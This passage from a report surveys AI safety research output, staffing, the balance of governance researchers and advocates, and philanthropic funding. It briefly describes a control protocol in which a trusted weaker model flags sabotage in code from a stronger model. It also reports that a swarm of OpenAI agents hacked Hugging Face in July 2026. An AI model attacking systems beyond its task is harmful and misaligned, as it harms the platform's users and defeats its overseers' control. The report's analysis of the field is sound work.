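One reader who knew interpretability well estimated that the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on the subject. The search covered papers on each company's website, plus preprints that had certain words in the title and a company researcher as first author, so it could miss papers with unusual titles. Readers also complained that the count depended on what each company called a paper. Anthropic's short research updates counted because its website listed them as papers, while comparable blog posts from Google DeepMind did not. Delaney and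 colleagues accepted that the method had limits but declined to add the missing items, because doing so for one company would have been unfair to the others.

The omission probably does not change the ranking. At least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers were Anthropic's. If the other seven all came from Google DeepMind and were only half of its interpretability papers, interpretability would account for 26 of 87 papers, or 30% instead of 24%. Human feedback would still lead with 36%.

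The other complaint was that counting papers is a crude way to measure safety research because it ignores their quality. This is harder to answer, since a paper that founds a new area counts the same as one that improves a benchmark score by one point. Citations are an alternative, but they introduce other errors. Strauss and colleagues found that papers from five large AI companies averaged 78 citations, against 22 for papers from six leading universities. They note, however, that their data lack one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which is more than the 8,127 for all the Anthropic papers in their sample combined.

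Secrecy also distorts counts of company papers, more in some areas than in others. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness is undercounted most, because a paper that explains a defence also helps people who want to get round it. Companies may keep a method secret for commercial reasons if it makes models both safer and more capable. Interpretability is relatively harmless to publish, so its share of the papers is likely to be higher than its share of the work.

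### The gap in research on products in use

Strauss and colleagues covered more institutions and a longer period. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

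The study uses fractional authorship to handle papers with authors from several institutions. Each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of the paper's authors. If a paper has ten authors, of whom two work at OpenAI, three at Stanford and five at institutions outside the sample, OpenAI gets 0.2 of a paper, Stanford gets 0.3, and the remaining half is not counted. Simple counting would have given OpenAI and Stanford one paper each, counting the same paper twice.

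The correction reduces the count of safety papers from 1,178 to 693, with 255 for the companies and 438 for the universities. It weights all authors equally, whether they ran every experiment or commented on a draft.

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with what it calls high-stakes deployment topics, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. These are shares of all the generative-AI papers in the sample, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so the 4% is not the share of the companies' safety research that looks at such topics.

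The study's figures allow a rough estimate of that second share. Strauss and colleagues give the proportion of papers on each topic that counted as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those proportions gives about 114 papers out of 693, or 16% of safety research, which is still modest but much less alarming than 4%.

The topics also come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which can include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. A paper that uses a language model to analyse financial news would match "financial" even if it never considers harm. A study of teenagers who grow attached to a chatbot could be missed if it uses none of the keywords.

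Some of the gaps still look real. The search found 22 papers on behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, but none covered addiction or emotional attachment. Only four papers in the whole sample dealt with moderation and filtering, which nearly every chatbot company uses. In Silva's count, too, only 0.8% of safety papers (about 17 in six years) draw on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers (about 200). Much of the research on AI in use is therefore in ethics papers, and a count that excludes them will leave it out.

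Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to commercial incentives and access to data. A company that runs a chatbot holds the logs of what users asked, what the model answered and what went wrong. If its researchers publish evidence of harm, customers may leave, regulators may take an interest, and lawyers may use the paper in court. University researchers have less to lose but lack the logs, so they work with databases of reported incidents, old or heavily summarised records of conversations, and their own tests of public models. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study conversations while protecting privacy, but it covered only people who use the company's app, not businesses that reach the model through its programming interface.

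The proposed remedy resembles trade reporting in financial markets. Companies would give approved researchers limited samples of their records, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Both companies and researchers would need some protection from lawsuits.

The paper counts fit a lack of data better than they fit a commercial motive. If companies avoided these topics mainly to protect their products, universities should publish far more on them, because they have no products to protect. The difference is only between 4% and 6%. A lack of data could hold universities back too. Academic fashion may also matter, and Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of ideas about existential risk. Companies certainly do some of this work privately, since they revise their models in response to users' experience. Publication counts show what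 outsiders can learn from, which is a serious concern in itself, but they don't measure how much a company knows.

All of this is post-deployment research, so the 4% and 6% do not measure the share of effort that goes to the deployment problem.

### Why papers and staff give different shares

Interpretability is large on both measures, with 28% of the tracker's safety papers and 20% of the active technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Its lead in papers makes sense because, as Delaney and colleagues note, it does not need the largest models and suits academic publishing, so a doctoral student with modest equipment can contribute.

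Organisations that specialise in evaluation employ 17% of technical staff, yet dangerous-capability evaluations make up 2.4% of the papers. Part of the gap comes from how papers are labelled, since counting red-teaming as evaluation raises the share of papers to 15%. The rest may exist because some evaluation work is never published. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has the largest group on the staff list, tests companies' models and may report the results privately to the developer instead of writing a conference paper.

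The widest gap between staffing and papers is in policy. McAleese counts 489 full-time equivalents in non-technical work, about 45% of everyone on the two lists, while policy and governance account for 1.1% of the tracker's papers. A year of policy work may produce a clause in a law, a draft inspection procedure for a treaty, or a change in a minister's position rather than a conference paper. Legal scholars and political scientists publish in their own journals, which the conference counts leave out.

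Even the governance papers at the conferences may be classed as ethics rather than safety, and this sorting can greatly change their share of the safety count. Silva found 21 safety papers on policy and governance, but the ethics class contains another 140 on regulation and standards. Moving those into the safety class would raise the policy share of safety papers from 1% to about 7%. Some of the 140 concern discrimination or privacy law and would not belong in a narrow count of safety.

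For this reason the tracker cannot settle Riggs's claim that less than 5% of the community works on enforcement and the deployment problem. Even if all 26 policy papers were about enforcement, the share would be only 1.1%, but a low share of papers does not show that few people work on the problem. Diplomats work on nuclear treaties, and a count of physics papers would miss almost all of them.

Control's low share of papers has a different explanation, because control is technical work that could appear at these conferences. It has 0.4% of the papers but about 2% of technical staff, even without counting control researchers at large companies. One reason is that the area is young. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly described itself as control research. The tracker's total starts in 2019, so it includes five years in which a paper was very unlikely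 to be called control research.

Another reason is that a classifier must choose a single subdomain for each paper. In one protocol from that first paper, a weaker but trusted model screens code written by a stronger model and flags possible sabotage for human review. If the abstract of a similar paper didn't include the word "control", a language model could reasonably file the paper under monitoring or scalable oversight. Counting all 53 monitoring papers as control would raise control's share to 2.7%.

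The two measures also cover different people, since most of the papers come from outside the organisations on the staff list. If all nine control papers were among the roughly 600 with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, control would make up 1.5% of that group, close to its share of staff.

Control researchers publish a lot outside conferences. An annual review of technical safety work that includes preprints and blog posts lists 22 outputs on control for the year to November 2025. That is more than twice the number of control papers that the three conferences accepted in eight years.

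## Counting researchers and advocates in AI governance

Staff lists and paper counts don't show how people in AI governance spend their time. McAleese put each policy organisation in a single category, so the only lobbyist at a think tank where everyone else writes reports is counted as a researcher. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe looked at individual jobs in the United States and counted 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates in full-time equivalents, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

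At the time, Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety laws and has since closed. The series of posts opens with an appeal for donations to the group and argues that the field should move people and money from research to advocacy. A high ratio of researchers to advocates supports that argument, so it matters how Green-Lowe arrived at it.

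### From job titles to a ratio

Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts counted as research staff, while government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists counted as advocacy staff. Green-Lowe divided managers according to the staff they supervised, and support staff according to each organisation's mix of work. People who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI counted as half.

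The count excludes technical alignment researchers, organisations that recruit or raise funds for the field, most students, professors with no link to a policy institute, and people who want to leave AI entirely to private companies. It also excludes government employees, because they are not supposed to push for particular policies. Since most inspectors and regulators work for governments, the count cannot be used to test Riggs's figure for enforcement either.

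Three other groups left out of the count are easy to add back. Green-Lowe excluded the Center for AI Policy's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, whose research mostly predicts trends. Green-Lowe also excluded British organisations, although three of them employed 64 researchers whose work Americans could use.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
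|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's figures | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the Center for AI Policy's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding the 64 British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Crediting researchers with some advocacy | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |

The last row covers researchers who also talk to policymakers. Green-Lowe assumed they spend 10% of their time on this, and counted each of those hours as half an hour of a full-time advocate's work because part-timers get less practice and have fewer contacts. On the same assumption, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy for research and advocacy to balance.

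Outsiders cannot check the count line by line because Green-Lowe has not published the list. Some groups on it present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. Green-Lowe thinks the groups' discretion is a mistake, but expected that publishing the list would start a quarrel and distract from the argument. Green-Lowe offered instead to show it to people with specific questions. All the information came from public pages and took a few hours to collect, so a sceptic could produce a rival count.

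As a rough comparison, McAleese's worldwide table lists 161 full-time equivalents under research and 79 under advocacy, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The ratio rises to 4.2 to 1 if everyone under governance, except the 50 officials at the European AI Office, also counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe's figure falls within that range, and a fair count seems very unlikely to find more advocates than researchers.

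### The case for more advocates

Green-Lowe believes that AI companies will release dangerous systems unless their incentives change, and that changing them mostly requires laws. On this view, research helps only by making advocates for those laws more effective, so there should be more advocates than researchers.

In one example, 1,000 workers have a year to build as many houses as they can on 300 acres. One of them should probably survey the land full-time, because a good layout helps the other 999. In a crew of two, a full-time surveyor would leave one person to do all the building.

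Green-Lowe sorts governance work by how many steps it is from changing companies' incentives. Legislators, regulators and judges can change those incentives directly. Advocates are one step away because they have to persuade these officials. Drafting model laws or running polls for advocates is two steps away, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theory is four. A theoretical paper changes what a company does only if someone uses it to criticise a policy, someone else then writes a better draft, and an advocate gets a politician to act on that draft. With fewer than 60 advocates in the country, Green-Lowe expects at least one of these steps to fail.

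Some of the evidence comes from meetings in Washington, where staff raised questions that could be answered without new research. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

The principle is too simple as a general rule about staffing, though. Flying is the central task in running an airliner, but the plane has two pilots and depends on far more people to maintain, load and guide it. A third and fourth pilot would add very little. Whether the central team should be the largest depends on how quickly each kind of work reaches diminishing returns.

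### A model of the best ratio

A simple model makes that condition explicit. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose that

output = *A* × *R*^*b*

Output here means progress towards good laws. Doubling the number of advocates doubles output, and research makes each advocate more effective. The exponent *b* measures how strongly research increases that effectiveness. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the research makes each advocate 41% more effective, and if *b* is 1, it makes each advocate twice as effective.

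Now hold the total number of people fixed and move a small amount of effort from research to advocacy. Per unit of effort moved, output rises by *R*^*b* because there are more advocates, and falls by *A* × *b* × *R*^(*b*−1) because each has less research to draw on. At the best split the gain equals the loss, which gives

*R* / *A* = *b*

The best number of researchers per advocate is therefore *b*, so a ratio of 3.6 to 1 is right only if *b* is about 3.6. In that case, doubling the research would make each advocate about 12 times as effective, which is hard to believe of a field with many general papers on the same risks. If extra research has diminishing returns, *b* is below 1 and advocates should outnumber researchers.

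| Value of *b* | Best number of researchers | Best number of advocates | Output compared with the 2025 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 65 | 194 | 2.4 times |
| 1/2 | 86 | 172 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 129 | 129 | 1.5 times |
| 3.6 | 202.5 | 55.75 | the same |

The most serious omission is time. A good study of how to inspect data centres can serve many advocates for years after its authors have moved on. Suppose that research never goes out of date, *b* is 0.5, and the field has nine years. The best plan is for everyone to do research for three years and then advocacy for six. This gives one researcher-year for every two advocate-years overall, but a headcount would show only researchers in the second year and only advocates in the fifth. So a ratio from a single year cannot show that the division of labour is wrong. This point also fits the case made by Green-Lowe, who accepts that a young field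 needed abstract research and argues that it now has enough.

Research also has readers outside the count, such as officials, company staff and advocates abroad. When *b* is 0.5, a total of 202.5 researchers would be right if their work also served about 350 other people who each did as much for good policy as one of the 56 advocates. Some of those 350 might be government employees, whom Green-Lowe left out.

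Advocacy may also have diminishing returns, since the twentieth advocate to visit the same senator probably achieves less than the first. If advocates have their own exponent, the best ratio is *b* divided by that exponent, so the field should split evenly if both are 0.5. People are also less interchangeable than the formula assumes, because someone who has chosen years of solitary reading and writing may be poor at lobbying. But none of this makes 3.6 look like a natural target. Justifying that ratio would take a large outside readership, steeply falling returns to advocacy, or a field still in its research phase.

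### Political will as the bottleneck

The head of the French think tank CeSIA used Green-Lowe's ratio in a mid-2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post proposes one to three advocates for every researcher in US AI governance, which corresponds to a *b* between one-third and 1 in the model. CeSIA does advocacy itself, and its head tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

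By political will, the post means how far policymakers have moved along a scale of belief:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem
- Level 1: convinced that AI poses an existential risk
- Level 2: actively pushing for measures against that risk
- Level 3: pushing for them even at some cost, or alone

CeSIA's head guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that at least a third of those met at international forums are not even at Level 0. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three seemed to be at Level 3. Green-Lowe, commenting on the post, suggested a finer scale of eight levels that separates private concern, public concern and action. That would be easier to measure because politicians'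 speeches are public, unlike their beliefs.

Only the figure for Congress comes from a count. The other estimates rest on one person's meetings, which is better evidence than Riggs had, but that person chose whom to meet. The number of members of Congress who speak about these risks was doubling about every five and a half months. This shows that political attention can grow quickly, but not whether advocates or more powerful models caused the growth.

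There is some evidence that meetings with lawmakers work. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 have supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. In Canada, according to CeSIA's head, a single ControlAI employee assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings. These are good results for so few people, but the reports come from the campaign and its admirers. Politicians also risk less by signing a statement than by voting on a contested bill.

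CeSIA's head expects a single meeting to achieve almost nothing. One study of voters found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The post therefore asks funders to stop treating repeated messages as waste, because officials often need to hear a warning from several independent people. Industry already repeats its own message. Of 97 high-level meetings about AI at the European Commission in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying and that the post cites. If advocates have to offset that much opposing effort, returns to extra advocacy may stay high for longer than they would without opposition.

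### What 1,534 submissions reveal

The post's largest body of evidence comes from the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Written submissions were meant to help inform that first session, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CeSIA collected 1,534 submissions (IT-Online reported "more than 1,500") and searched them for exact strings. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, or 34%. Only 32 mentioned biological risk, 15 "superintelligence", 15 "artificial general intelligence", and one "takeover".

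The comparison between these words is uneven because a search for "cyber" also finds "cybersecurity" and "cyberbullying", while a search for "artificial general intelligence" misses submissions that use only "AGI". A reader of the post had an AI model check every submission for the idea of losing control of AI rather than for specific words, and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised it or something close to it. CeSIA's head then used another model to reread the 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had tagged for AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of these, or 0.6% of all submissions, described extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. The post now gives both results, because people can worry about losing control of AI without expecting extinction.

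Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of what policymakers believe. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share. The meeting's agenda was also broad. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and gaps in access to AI among the recurring themes. An organisation that wrote about electricity and computing power in its own country may have had no opinion on AI takeover or thought it off topic.

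The submissions show which concerns reached a forum with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Loss of control received little attention in them, so campaigners could usefully press governments there to discuss it.

CeSIA's head attributes part of the silence to self-censorship and gives an example. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission that named no specific risk. They feared that if it named a risk officials doubted, the officials would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA pushed for the risks to be included, then declined to sign and sent its own text. A word search can't distinguish people who hide a belief from people who don't hold it, so it is unclear how common this is.

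### Safety practices that companies leave unused

Low awareness matters more when there are known measures to ask governments for, and CeSIA's head argues in the post that there are already many. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 59%.

Those two figures support the claim only in part. The 24-point gap between them represents practices that at least one company had already adopted, so ignorance is a poor excuse for the other companies. The other 41 points represent things that no company did well enough. Unwillingness may also explain some of that shortfall, but some may be due to a lack of workable methods, and the score does not separate the two. The ratings also date from 2024.

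Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a clearer example. Experts have recommended it for years and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but as of mid-2026 it was still not mandatory. Companies also seldom report incidents. And more than a year after Anthropic published a method for blocking dangerous requests, smaller developers still had no ready-made version to install, so each safety team had to build its own. This last gap is part of the deployment problem, which Riggs suspected the field of neglecting, and closing it takes engineers at least as much as lobbyists.

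Some readers doubted that existing practices would be enough. CeSIA's head had quoted Buck Shlegeris, a researcher known for work on control, as saying that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. One reader vaguely remembered Shlegeris limiting this to systems of roughly human ability. CeSIA's head accepted that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and defended the claim only for current and near-future systems, adding that incident reports and outside evaluations would also show when present methods stop working. This is a good argument for adopting these practices even if they turn out to be inadequate. Companies have little reason to publish such data voluntarily.

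### Objections from critics and readers

More advocacy could produce bad laws that are hard to repeal. *Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical research in AI governance, warns that poorly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules may fail to make products safe, burden researchers, and protect large companies from smaller competitors. It calls for research to make current proposals work. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, also fears locking in the wrong rules, and doubts that the US government would use new powers well. CeSIA's head replies that Ball simply thinks catastrophe is less likely, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is close to 50%, doing nothing is much more dangerous than passing a clumsy law.

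That reply assumes the law would reduce the danger. Green-Lowe estimates that the Center for AI Policy's proposals would cost government and industry about $1.06 billion a year, and values a human life, conservatively, at $1 million. On those figures, a law that lowered the chance of a billion deaths by only one in a million would nearly pay for a year of its costs. But a law that raised the chance by the same amount would do equally large harm. With stakes this high, whether a law raises or lowers the risk matters far more than what it costs to comply. Researchers are needed to find out which it does, and this is the best argument against cutting research too far.

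Awareness can also backfire when people have no concrete proposal to support. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argues that alarm may then contribute to a race or inspire new AI companies, as it inspired OpenAI. He has also compared safety campaigners to environmentalists who blocked nuclear power. A reader replying in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* agreed that advocacy can do harm, but pointed out that climate campaigners also won national legislation and moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology.

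The two sides disagree about how concrete a proposal must be. Ngo considers "make companies pass safety tests" too vague until someone describes the tests. Others expect governments to fill in such details once they want to act, as agencies often do. CeSIA's head says in a post that usable proposals now exist, including the code of practice under the EU's AI law, but also asks for research on how the European AI Office should judge companies' risk models, with enforcement about to begin in August 2026. Enforcers may therefore still need research after advocates have won a law.

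Political will might also rise without advocates as AI grows more powerful. CeSIA's head concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of cyberattacks, may have raised political awareness more than all civil society groups combined. In ministerial meetings, however, the concern was limited to cyberattacks, and some officials still suspected marketing hype. The post concludes that a crisis leads to good rules only if someone has prepared officials to understand it and has a proposal ready. This is plausible, but it is a clearer argument for preparation than for any particular number of advocates.

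Research may also uncover dangers that nobody has thought of, and CeSIA's head says it should continue for this reason. One reader worried about systems that keep learning after release. If today's tests cannot measure how such systems change, campaigners could use their influence to make the wrong tests compulsory. CeSIA's head answered that good risk management includes checking whether the tests still work, and has elsewhere asked funders to support research that might prove the whole strategy wrong.

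A professional advocate who commented on the post objected to treating all research as a rival to advocacy. Corporate lobbyists have a lot of data on what persuades different audiences, while safety campaigners have very little. The commenter described a Social Change Lab trial, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how accounts of 11 harms affected people's willingness to act. Job losses were the harm people raised first on their own, but reading about them was among the least effective at getting people to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

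## Who funds the work, and on what

Grant records offer another way to see how the field divides its effort. Each grant has an amount, a date, a recipient and usually a stated purpose, so in principle anyone can total the funding for each problem area. Funding also covers computing, which headcounts leave out. Computing costs more now that researchers use AI agents.

The fullest recent summary is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects that applicants describe publicly. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, and the 2026 column combines grants already made with plans for the rest of the year.

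| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30m | $100m |
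| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | not known | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform where donors share evaluators | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
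| Four smaller funders | | $7m | $33m |
| Total | | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient Giving changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025.

The expected total for 2026 is more than three times the 2025 figure. McAleese's growth rates suggest that staff numbers rise by roughly a fifth to a third each year, so money is growing much faster than the number of people available to spend it.

### Faults in the totals

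Adding up grants counts some money more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a regranting fund, the fund passes $8 million of it on to a research group, and the group spends $1 million of that on fellowships. The three records add up to $19 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. Similarly, BlueDot Impact received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and has made 1,276 small grants of its own, worth $9.15 million. Manifund expects such overlaps to make little difference to the overall picture. They matter more for the smaller funders, which often pass on one another's money.

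Many grants also serve several purposes. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the money pays for both research and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people). Counting the whole sum as research would overstate research funding, but the announcement doesn't provide enough information to divide it between the two.

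Public databases are also incomplete and subject to revision. Coefficient's database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution. The 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Large grants tend to cover several years, so an area's share can jump in the year a grant is announced and then fall sharply while the recipients are still spending the money.

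The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, since they do not publish those budgets. Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is an invented figure, those companies would spend about $373 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. Delaney and colleagues found that companies published more on human feedback in training than on any other safety topic, so including company budgets would probably raise alignment's share.

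### What the money is for

Funders sort their spending by programme or grant round, and these rarely match the problem areas. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and biosecurity, gives one combined figure for technical safety, security and field-building. It was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

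A finer breakdown exists only for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of $28 million in recorded technical grants, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. That share is probably out of date, because the Resolution grant is for alignment research and is nearly six times that total.

Coefficient Giving names four large grants from 2026: the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Alignment would get just over half of this money, and Redwood, which is known mainly for control, would get about 23%. But the four grants make up less than a third of the total expected for the year, and Coefficient chose them as examples of its ambition.

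SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 main round. Its "Freedom" track received 49%, the "Main" track 21% and the "Fairness" track 13%. Another 16% went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the human recommenders' choices. It is hard to tell from these names whether a grant pays for research, advocacy or something else. Tallinn's published priorities are more informative and include data-centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which require enforcement.

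The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5–6 million a year, mostly in small grants to individuals and new projects, but gave only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026 and is sending most of its last $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, lists technical safety, governance, field-building and forecasting as its areas, but had published no grants as of 1 November.

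Government programmes often have narrower purposes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for alignment. This money is hard to assign to one sector because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and other outside backers contribute, and nobody has published how much each pays. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

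Very little of the money is explicitly labelled for work related to enforcement. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on the role of countries other than the United States and China, and verifying agreements is one of several topics. The maximum prize and the whole of that call add up to $30 million, or 1.6% of the expected 2026 total. This cannot confirm Riggs's guess of less than 5%, since grants to policy institutes and advocacy groups must also pay for some enforcement work.

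### How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total in the table, or 67% excluding a fund for several kinds of catastrophic risk.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by the result gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration:

effective number of funders = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

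This number was 1.8 in 2025 for the funders with known amounts. It rises to 3.0 on the figures expected for 2026, mostly because of the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis.

Counting institutions understates how concentrated the funding is, because some of them share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29.03 million, or 46%, of SFF's 2026 round and is also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, most of it from Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started. Just over $200 million came from other donors, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

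The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

Acknowledgements in research papers look even more lopsided. In the tracker of three machine-learning conferences, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, while 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder. Yet those 120 are only 5% of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers. The count probably misses some researchers whom Coefficient funds through general grants to their employers, because they do not thank the original donor. Even so, universities, companies and public research agencies presumably pay for most of the academic work. Coefficient has much more influence over organisations that specialise in AI safety than over safety research as a whole.

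### Steering without a public plan

Coefficient Giving tries to shape the field as well as respond to it. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders who will work on "critical, basic problems that no one owns", with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team describes a more direct method, "active grantmaking". Staff outline an organisation that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it.

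The post lists gaps that Coefficient would like to fill, including:

- technology for verifying international AI treaties
- a better system for reporting incidents
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the wild
- policy work in neglected countries

The treaty technology is enforcement work, and the tools would help with post-deployment research. According to the post, the gaps remain mainly because funders receive too few promising applications. If so, the shortage Riggs suspected is not due to funders overlooking the problem. But people also apply for what they think a dominant funder will support, so years of grants for other work may help explain the lack of applications.

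This falls short of the plan Riggs wanted, because a list of gaps does not set shares for the problem areas or describe an end state. Coefficient has also spread its decisions among more people. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. SFF has even less central direction. It relied on 12 part-time recommenders in 2026. It expected the Freedom track to receive $2–4 million, but the track received $31.22 million.

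A grant to one organisation can still determine whether a small area survives. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient had also helped Redwood get started, and by McAleese's count that year, Redwood had 10 of the 11 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations specialising in AI control. Outside companies and governments, the field of control therefore depended heavily on one funder for its existence.

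Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger argued that governments move too slowly and have trouble keeping staff, that companies should not regulate themselves, and that regulators could hire the experts later. These are reasons for philanthropy to fund outside expertise in general, but they do not explain why Redwood should get $36 million rather than $10 million. The grant soon proved useful. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach.

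The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, closed in 2025 for lack of money, after holding more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Most institutional donors had declined to fund it, though SFF had backed it more than once.

Most of what is known about the other funders' reasons comes second-hand from the Center's former staff. Some funders worried that a weak advocacy group could take up policymakers' limited time at the expense of a better one. They also feared that advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. People familiar with the funders also blamed the Center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, some staff did not suit their jobs, and two founding members left early amid disagreements over direction.

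US tax rules also make advocacy harder to fund, regardless of its merit. Donors cannot deduct gifts to organisations set up mainly for advocacy, and many foundations avoid such gifts or cannot make them. One former staff member estimated that direct advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding, but gave a range of 1% to 15% because many such grants are private. The best guess of someone familiar with the field's funding was 2.5%. Both estimates come from a post that argues for more advocacy.

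Coefficient's size alone cannot explain the closure. The other funders in the table gave about $157 million in 2025, and the Center had only ten staff, so a few of them could have kept it open. Coefficient had supported another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it did not refuse to fund all advocacy. It seems more likely that several funders reached similar conclusions, which may happen more often if they hire similar people and hear the same advice.

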